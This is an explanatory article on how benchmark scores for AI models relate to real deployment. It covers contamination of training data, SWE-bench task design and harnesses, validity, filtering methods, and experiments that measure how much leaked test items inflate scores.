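# How far AI benchmark results carry over to real deployment: contamination, simulated environments and missing organisational constraints

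## What does a benchmark score claim about work outside the benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and developers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, while others ask a system to repair software, book a flight or operate a desktop computer. Deployment is the use of a system for real work, with real users and consequences. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers often treat those scores as forecasts of how the model will do in deployment. These forecasts can be wrong because test material leaked into the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or because the test's simulated workplace differs from the real one. They can also be wrong because tests usually leave out organisational constraints, the limits that other people and rules put on work, such as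 who must approve a change, who may see a file and who is responsible for a mistake.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of tasks, each with a problem and a criterion for success. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and limits during the test. A grader then decides whether the attempt passes. The grader may be a program, a second language model working from written criteria, or a person. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed.

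In a static test, such as a multiple-choice science exam, the system answers a question and the grader checks the answer. An interactive test is for agents, models that act over many steps through tools such as a terminal, browser or email account. Each action changes what the agent faces next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The grader also has to check the outcome as well as the agent's final message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Some interactive tests add a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. These features make the test more like a real job, but they also add more ways for the two to differ.

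An agent's results vary from run to run, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows how many attempts it covers. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single run, pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share solved in all k. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on every task, over three independent runs it will solve about 98% of the tasks at least once but only 42% every time. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about the higher figure, while a customer-service department has more use for the lower one because each customer gets one attempt.

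### How a SWE-bench task works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a coding benchmark, from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub users report bugs and request features in short posts called issues. Another programmer may respond with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's automated tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

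For each task, the harness restores the code to its state before the fix. The model gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the codebase (438,000 lines on average), and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. It does not get the tests. The grader applies the patch, then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. If any test fails, the attempt fails. The human-written fix is the reference solution, the known correct answer.

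One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The issue reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks the result of running kernS on that same expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task because the issue clearly describes the behaviour being tested. Many tasks were less fair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Model announcements routinely included scores on that version until OpenAI audited it again and stopped using it, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

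SWE-bench also shows how much a score depends on the harness. In the original experiments, a search program picked out some files and the model wrote its patch in one go, which is close to a static test. Other programmers soon built harnesses that gave models more help. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset with an early search-based harness and 28.3% on the same tasks with the best harness then available. A firm that deploys a model with a different harness from the one used for the published score is in effect deploying a different system.

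### Why test data stay apart from training data

A model that trained on a question may answer it from memory, which is poor evidence of how it will do on a new one. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The standard precaution in machine learning is to split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training part, and rank the models on the other part. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the field's "one simple trick". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. After AI researchers had promised it a great deal and delivered little, the agency began in the late 1980s to set concrete problems, publish data for building systems, and score the results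 on data that no contestant had seen.

What such a held-out score supports can be put exactly. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system passes task i and 0 if it fails. The score on n tasks is the average

s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the quantity of interest is p, the probability that the system passes a fresh task from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make s a sound estimate of p. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent random draws from a single population. And there must be enough of them. Under these conditions the standard error of the score is √(s(1−s)/n). For 80% on 500 tasks that comes to 1.8 percentage points, so p probably lies between 76.5% and 83.5%.

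Evaluators often leave unclear whether they are reporting a model's score on the benchmark's questions or estimating its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different score.

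SWE-bench fits two of the conditions poorly. Its tasks are not a random sample of software work. They are merged, tested fixes to 12 well-known Python libraries, so p refers at best to more fixes of that kind and not, for example, to work on a bank's payroll system in Java. Independence is also harder to secure than it was for DARPA, which handed out the training data itself. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model on data from 37 other projects so that none of it overlapped with the test. They had no such control over companies that train models on the public internet, where the 12 test projects and their fixes are available.

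### From a score of 80% to 80% of the work

Suppose a software firm reads that an agent scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified and expects it to resolve four in five of the firm's own issues. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this kind of reasoning as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. The firm's inference from the score relies on at least four assumptions, which people who quote benchmark scores seldom state.

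One assumption is that the test items were new to the model. Contamination breaks this assumption. If some of the fixes were in the training data, part of the 80% comes from recall, which won't help with the firm's private code. Benchmark-specific tuning, which means training towards a benchmark's style or task type without using its actual items, is a subtler problem. The items are still new, but the model has had more training on this kind of task than on the work the firm will give it.

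The firm also assumes that the test setting resembles its own, and simulated environments put that assumption at risk. An agent on SWE-bench works alone on a frozen copy of one project, from an issue that somebody eventually resolved. At the firm, the issue report may be wrong, its author may be on holiday, and other people are changing the code at the same time. Benchmarks for office work or customer service depend even more on simulation, because they must imitate people as well as software. The test may also lack the firm's organisational constraints, since an agent in a test typically has every permission its task requires.

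Using a benchmark score to predict performance at work also assumes that work which passes the grader is usable. SWE-bench's tests check how the code behaves when it runs. A patch can pass them and still be unreadable or break the firm's security policy, in which case a reviewer would reject it. Most of the harm from leaving out organisational constraints comes from this gap between passing the tests and being usable. The grader can also fail good work. In one task from the original SWE-bench, described by OpenAI, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its options. The hidden test checks for a warning message with exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. A good repair would therefore fail, and the score would understate what the agent can do.

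Last, the mix of tasks has to match, and here an inference can go wrong with no fault in the test at all. By the screeners' estimates, 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer less than 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour, which leaves 259 in between. Imagine an agent that solves 95% of the short tasks, 75% of the middling ones and 40% of the long ones. Its score is

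(196 × 0.95 + 259 × 0.75 + 45 × 0.40) / 500 ≈ 80%.

If half of a team's work is long tasks, 30% medium and 20% short, the same agent will succeed on about 62% of it. The success rates are invented, but the benchmark's weights are real, and few teams will have the same ones. A benchmark that selects tasks by whether a failing test later passes will also leave out work such as getting a budget approved or finding out what a client wants, because that work produces no such test.

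Freiesleben and Zezulka use a comparison from the educational theorist Michael Kane, who likened such steps to the spans of a bridge, since one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. They recommend narrowing the inference to what the evidence can support. The firm might ask only which of two agents will do better on its issues. Benchmark scores can still support an answer despite a good deal of contamination or faulty grading, as long as these help or hurt both agents to about the same extent.

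### Construct, external and predictive validity

Psychologists and educational testers have argued for decades about what a test score shows beyond the test itself, a question they call validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view that validity depends on how a score is used and is not a property of the test itself. For example, an ordinary driving test is a reasonable basis for letting someone drive a car but a poor one for hiring a lorry driver. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI, starting from the claim someone wants to make.

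Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written test on road signs measures knowledge of road signs, not driving ability, however carefully examiners mark it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly warns against concluding that a system reasons like an expert mathematician because it solves olympiad problems. The conclusion may be true of a particular system, but it needs other evidence. Contamination weakens construct validity because it turns a test of problem-solving partly into a test of memory.

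External validity concerns whether a result holds for other tasks, people and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) frames this as the question "To whom and where do findings generalize?" A learner who passes a driving test on a dry afternoon in a quiet town has shown real driving ability, but the examiner does not know whether that ability extends to a motorway at night in snow. The firm's assumptions about setting and task mix are assumptions about external validity.

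Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. To check it for the driving test, one would follow candidates for some years and see whether those with better marks had fewer crashes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) places it under criterion validity, the agreement between a score and some external yardstick. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. The written test on road signs might predict crashes fairly well because careful people study for it, even though it doesn't measure driving skill. That prediction would still be useful to an insurer, and a firm choosing a coding agent is in much the same position. Checking predictive validity also tests the whole chain of assumptions at once, but doesn't show which of them failed. It requires records of what happened after deployment, and Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026),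 in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, still list predictive validity among the subjects that need research.

### Purchasing, forecasting and safety decisions

Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs promote new models with coding results and that companies use the same results to decide what to buy. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST also expects evaluation reports to inform procurement, but cautions that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. Even a perfect forecast of an agent's performance would not settle whether to buy it. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the move from performance to decision as a separate inference, which depends on costs and benefits. An agent that fails one time in five may be worth buying if its failures are obvious and easy to undo, but it may cost more than it saves if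 an engineer needs an afternoon to find each one.

Forecasters care about the trend in scores. OpenAI has used coding benchmarks to track and forecast how well its models can act on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Rising scores show rising ability only if the other influences on the scores stay constant. Growing contamination can make scores rise faster, and broken tasks can make them level off near the top, when the only unsolved problems left are ones whose tests reject every correct solution.

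A benchmark score that is too high can lose a buyer money, but someone assessing whether a model has become dangerously capable has more to fear from a score that is too low. OpenAI had this worry in 2024 about SWE-bench, one of its measures of risk from autonomous models, because faulty tests were making the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which withdrew the company's endorsement of a successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Regulators have a related difficulty. Tabassi and colleagues point out that if benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in deployment, it remains unclear what evidence anyone could use to certify an agent.

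## How does test material get into training data?

Test material can enter a large language model's training data at each stage of training, usually by accident. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus, a huge collection of writing mostly from the web. Next, in instruction training, it learns from examples of requests with good answers. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores.

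### Routes into the training data

The most direct route is through the benchmark's own files. Researchers publish them on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face so that others can repeat the test, and the programs that gather web text for training collect them too. Even if a developer skips those files, other people will have copied their contents. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) points to blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions. It also points to developers who deliberately include test items to raise their leaderboard rankings. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced some copies to their origin. Makers of other quizzes or benchmarks had reused questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and writers had quoted questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as examples.

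Some test material was online before the benchmark existed. The fixes behind SWE-bench's tasks were already in public code, and the projects' documentation may describe them too. OpenAI gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites, where the hidden tests require a parameter named edit_only that the issue does not ask for. While working on the task, its GPT-5.2 model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, a change listed in that version's release notes. Deleting every copy of SWE-bench from a training corpus could still leave those notes in.

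Developers also train on text written by other language models. This text can contain test items if the model that wrote it had learned them, or if someone used benchmark problems as a starting point. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives the share of documents in each training source that overlapped with a benchmark. The highest rates were in reasoning examples for instruction training (0.026%) and in model-written pretraining texts (0.017%).

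Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with answers that a program can check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data. The team has since corrected the mistake. Most companies do not publish their reinforcement-learning tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely those tasks resemble the benchmarks.

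### Copies, paraphrases and practice

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) sorts contamination by how close the training material is to the test. In exact contamination, the training data contain copies of test items. In semantic-level contamination, they contain other text with the same meaning as a test item, usually a paraphrase. In domain-level contamination, they contain different items from the same source as the test, as when a developer trains on one half of a benchmark and tests on the other.

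Domain-level contamination is a form of benchmark-specific tuning, since it involves neither test items nor rewordings of them. An evaluator who knows which test items leaked can repair a score by dropping them and scoring the rest. Dropping items doesn't correct for benchmark-specific tuning, because the tuning may help on every item, including ones that nobody has seen.

The line between a semantic copy and ordinary learning is also unclear. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their pairs, the test item comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training example is a function that does the same thing with different code, and any large collection of Python code would be expected to contain one.

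### Filtering by matching word sequences

Developers usually search training data for test items by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The filter in *K2-Horizon* uses runs of eight tokens. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, and indexes their eight-token runs. It then scans every training document. When it finds an indexed run, it extends the match token by token and computes an overlap score. Rare runs add more to the score, and short test items require a closer match. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, removing 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. Of those matches, 84.6% were with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or its harder successor MMLU-Pro.

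Suppose a test contains this question, and the filter works with whole words for simplicity:

"A farmer sells 12 eggs a day at 30 cents each. How much does she earn in a week?"

The question has 19 words and therefore 12 runs of eight words, beginning with "a farmer sells 12 eggs a day at". If a homework site has copied it, all 12 runs match and the filter deletes the page. Another site has this version:

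"Every day a woman sells a dozen eggs from her farm for 30 cents apiece. What does she make in seven days?"

The two versions share no run of words longer than two ("30 cents" and "does she"), so the filter leaves the page in the corpus, even though the calculation and the answer, $25.20, are the same. Lowering n to two would catch the paraphrase, but the filter would then also delete any page that mentions 30 cents.

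Filters do little better on real data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on the semantic duplicates they had found for MBPP and CodeForces, a collection of programming-contest problems. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can survive the removal of exact copies, including fragments of solutions, discussions, and examples distilled from another model's output.

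### How much of the tests the corpora contain

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites early figures from model developers. The GPT-3 report of 2020 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as potentially contaminated, and the Llama 2 report of 2023 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. Both figures are now dated because corpora and benchmarks have changed.

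Xu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of text and looked up items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
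|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| SQuAD | reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA | graduate science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench | software repair | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

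Newer tests are absent from training data at first and then leak into it, though the 10% figure for AIME 2024 represents only three questions. DCLM-baseline probably has more overlap than the 2025 text in the last column because it draws on a decade of web crawls rather than a single one. For 82.6% of the contaminated items in DCLM-baseline, the dataset also contained the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. The low figure for SWE-bench is only weak evidence that it is uncontaminated, because a search for copied test items would have missed the Django release notes.

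*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports much less overlap. Its audit covered 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks and used GPT-3's rule, which counts a shared run of 13 words as a match. In nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched. The other three, including MMLU, mostly shared background passages with the corpus rather than leaked answers. But the audit searched samples of at most a million documents per corpus. A sample of that size will almost certainly miss a question that occurs on two pages out of a billion, while Xu and colleagues, who searched whole corpora, would find it. So both results can be right. Nearly all documents are clean, as the tiny percentages in *K2-Horizon* also suggest, but the full corpus still contains a good part of a popular test.

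Measured contamination rises again when paraphrases are counted. Spiesberger and colleagues used a program that places texts with similar content close together to find the training examples nearest each test item, then had a language model judge them. Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. These figures may be too low, since the search covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They may also be too high, because each problem had at least 100 candidates, and a judge that wrongly accepted just 1% of them would give most problems a false duplicate. The accuracy of the figures therefore depends heavily on the second, stronger model that rechecked the accepted pairs.

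All these searches need the training data, which most companies keep secret. Chai and colleagues note that overlap checks are infeasible even for most open-source models, because their developers release the model without the data. Outsiders can look for the questions on the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar searched for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% online with their answers, which shows only that a developer could have collected them. Outsiders can also test the finished model for signs of memorisation, which is less direct. Spiesberger and colleagues worry about the incentives, since the Olmo team exposed itself to criticism by publishing data that other developers hide.

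### Answers that an agent finds during the test

An agent with web access may find the answer during the test even if its training data were clean. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their main agent found pages containing the answers to about a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% of the time on the next step, counting missing answers as wrong.

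Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so frequent leakage doesn't necessarily inflate a score by much if the model can answer most of the questions without searching. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% across their benchmarks. Restricting an agent's search to certain sources helps only if those sources don't contain the answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated medical sources, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in the PubMed database.

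A test is unrealistic if an agent can find the answers on a quiz site, because a new patient's diagnosis won't be there. Banning search would also be unrealistic, since looking things up is a legitimate part of research. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search and publishing a log of what each one read.

### Canary strings, gated datasets and private tests

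Benchmark makers try to keep their tests out of training data by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file. The code should occur nowhere else, so a developer can search a corpus for it and delete any document that contains it. The method fails when someone copies a question without the code or when a developer never runs the search. It also cannot mark material that was public before the benchmark. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for canary strings and password-protecting the files.

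A gated dataset requires users to register and accept terms, which keeps out automatic crawlers, but a single registered user can still make the questions public by reposting them. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that test items can also get back into training data through merged datasets and through training on another model's output. In a private test, the evaluator keeps the questions secret. To run it, the evaluator must either obtain the model, which companies are often unwilling to hand over, or send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could store them. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for errors, which matters because reviewers found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench.

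Benchmark developers can also replace questions before they leak. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench, a test of questions about images, by writing new questions about recent pictures from the web. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30, and 96% of the answers passed a manual check. Six models' average scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation for scores on individual tasks was only 0.52. The new version therefore preserves overall comparisons between models better than comparisons on individual tasks, and its questions will leak too.

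### A test that models can take but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that is useless for training. They start with a plain-text dataset D and a transformation φ. The published form φ(D) is contamination-resistant with respect to a model M if it meets two conditions:

- M(φ(D)) yields valid task performance, so the test still works.
- Training steps on φ(D), which follow the gradient ∇θ L(Mθ, φ(D)) of a loss function L with respect to the model's parameters θ, fail to improve the model's generalised performance.

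Taken literally, the second condition is too weak, because memorising test answers can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its general performance. Presumably the condition should also rule out a rise in the benchmark score. Under the proposal, it must also be impractical to recover D from φ(D), the model must answer about equally well from both forms, M(φ(D)) ≈ M(D), and evaluators must be able to convert φ(D) for other models.

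The method works because Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a question's tokens to train on it but can answer it using only the intermediate results from reading it. These results are a store of numbers called the KV cache and one further internal state. Benchmark makers would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the anchor model's intermediate results, with the answer in plain text. Anyone testing a different model would first translate the results into that model's internal format.

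The method has considerable drawbacks. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, which heavy compression could cut to about 350 megabytes. Translation may introduce errors, and the evidence that it can work comes from related techniques, as Al-Lawati and colleagues have not built such a benchmark. People could no longer read the questions to check them. The questions might not stay secret either, because researchers have already recovered text from the caches of some models, and an anchor model that can answer a question from its cache might repeat the question on request. The method also suits single questions with separate answers far better than interactive tests. Al-Lawati and colleagues class highly dynamic agent benchmarks, which most resemble deployment, as incompatible or only partly compatible with it.

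## How much does exposure to test material raise a score?

Suppose that a model saw a share c of a benchmark's items during training. Let p be its success rate without exposure and q its success rate on the items it saw. Its observed score is then

(1 − c)p + cq

and the inflation, the amount by which this exceeds p, is

c(q − p).

Suppose 30% of a test's items leaked into training (c = 0.3), and a model passes 80% of those items (q = 0.8) but would have passed only 50% without the exposure (p = 0.5). If it also passes 50% of the remaining items, it scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 59%, and 9 points of that are inflation. The inflation equals c × (q − p), but searches for overlap estimate only c. If the model learned nothing from the leaked items, q equals p and there is no inflation, however large the overlap. A 30% overlap can add at most 1.5 points for a model that would have passed 95%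 of the test anyway, and at most 27 for one that would have passed 10%.

### Easier items and gains that spread

The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and those circulate less. Spiesberger and colleagues found that semantic duplicates were also more common for the easier CodeForces problems.

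Suppose the model in the example would have solved 70% of the leaked items without seeing them. For its clean score to be 50%, it must solve about 41% of the others. Exposure now raises its success on the leaked items by only 10 points, to 80%, so the inflation is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 points and the score is 53%. An evaluator who compares the two groups will see 80% against 41% and put the inflation at nearly 12 points. Dropping the leaked items gives a score of 41%, 9 points too low, and marking them all wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes, gives 29%.

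Exposure can also raise a model's score on items it was not trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of story-form reasoning puzzles. After ten passes through the data, these models beat cleanly trained ones by 13 to 17 points on that half and by 10 to 11 points on the other. Comparing the two halves would therefore miss most of the effect. For one model, Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse. In their other experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the models had probably learned something about this type of puzzle and little about reasoning in general.

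Researchers get around these problems by planting test items of their choice in a model's training data. They can then compare that model with one that did not see the items.

### Test items planted in pretraining

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model they tested this way fell back to roughly zero. Models this small cannot do competition maths, so nearly the whole score came from recitation. The exposure was also very high, since 100 copies of MATH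 make up about 2% of the largest model's training text.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens of text. In that text they planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of sentences from a translation test, along with the reference translations. They scored the models with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. The planted copies inflated scores by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger. Since good translations are also good training material, the models might have become better translators, so the researchers also tested them on the following year's test, which they had not seen. Average gains were up to 26 points larger on the planted test than on the new one, so most of the improvement at the high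 end was inflation.

### Test items planted after pretraining

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote new tasks that models could only guess at without inside information. A Python task might ask for the records whose value is at least some threshold, and give the model a code and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9). Only a private list links the code to the right threshold, so a model that has not seen the list has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. A program inserts the model's choice into working code and runs it on hidden data.

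There were 2,048 such tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, a database query language. Singh split each language's tasks into two halves and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model, on each half. Every task therefore had one adapter trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gain. During training, each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats. The table gives the success rates on the original wording, then the gain from exposure in percentage points on that wording and on two altered versions of the tasks.

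| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain, same wording | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

These gains are values of q − p, because the exposed adapter had seen every item that counted towards its score. If 30% of a benchmark's items leaked in this way, scores would rise by only 1 to 3 points. The models still gave the wrong answer about two times in three after 64 exposures, perhaps partly because Singh applied the adapters at less than half strength. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma gained more than Mistral on SQL but less on Python, and the settings differed between the two models, so the experiment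 is weak evidence about the effect of model size. Singh also trained only one adapter for each combination, and the error margins don't cover variation between training runs.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, found larger effects with ordinary school maths. They fine-tuned each of four models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 leaked GSM8K questions mixed with other material, going through the data three times. Compared with 100 held-back questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The effect was largest for OLMo-2-1B, but much of it came from a drop in accuracy on the held-back questions. In one run, fine-tuning cut that accuracy by 34 points, while exposure protected accuracy on the leaked questions.

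Rewording eliminated the gain in Schaeffer's experiment, but most of the gain remained in these two. One likely reason is that a model can apply a short memorised answer to a reworded question more easily than a long memorised solution. The stage of training may also matter. In Wei, Godbole and colleagues' *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, a model whose pretraining data included paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the originals. The models in the fine-tuning experiments had already learned to answer questions and lacked only the specific answers.

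### Answers, format, length and sampling

A leaked question raises a score much less if the answer is missing. Kocyigit and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects when they planted only the original sentences or only the translations. Planting both in separate places had a larger effect, and pairing them in the test's format had the largest. Most contaminated items in the DCLM-baseline corpus came with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, which makes their presence more worrying.

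Leaking answers in the wrong format can even lower a score. Opoku and Banahene leaked ARC science questions to a model with the answers written as letters, such as "Answer: A." But their scoring program showed the model no letters and compared only the probability it assigned to the text of each option. The training led the model to favour the option listed first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they leaked the same questions with the text of the right option, the model answered all 100 correctly, 49 points above its accuracy on the held-back questions.

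The number of copies needed to raise a score depends on the kind of answer the test requires. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens gained accuracy on three tests after a single copy, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise the material. Two of the three tests were multiple-choice, where a slight shift in preference towards the right option is enough. A model writing out a memorised solution must get every step right.

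Schaeffer and colleagues saw the effect of a single copy too, but in the loss and not in the score. The loss measures how improbable a model finds the correct text. They fitted the curve

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation spent on training and E is a floor that no amount of computation would get below. For clean models the floor was 3.594. Almost every model that had seen even one copy of the test was already below it, and with 316 copies the floor itself fell to 0.035. The clean floor is an extrapolation from very small models, but the result does show that a leak can change a model well before its score moves.

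Long answers make recitation harder. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token of a memorised solution right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. The chance per token depends partly on temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the likeliest one. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of Schaeffer's largest model by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. At temperature 0, length made almost no difference to heavily contaminated models. A leak that inflates a published score at one temperature can therefore have no effect at another.

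Exposure also raises a score only if the model already has some ability at the task. Kocyigit and colleagues kept Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese out of the training text except for up to 100 copies of test sentences, and translation scores for those languages stayed below 2 BLEU. But among languages the models did know, scores were inflated more for translation out of English, where the models were already weaker.

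### What models forget

The strongest evidence that overlap between training and test data doesn't prove a score is inflated comes from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024). They planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Their initial results resemble those of other studies. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, called the "Chinchilla" amount after the model that popularised it.

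| Parameters | Questions not seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Developers usually train models well beyond the Chinchilla amount of data, and the gains from exposure then shrink. In the smallest model Bordt and colleagues tested, 12 copies of each question spread through training raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but they could not distinguish the gain from zero at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. They also planted questions early in a long training run. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

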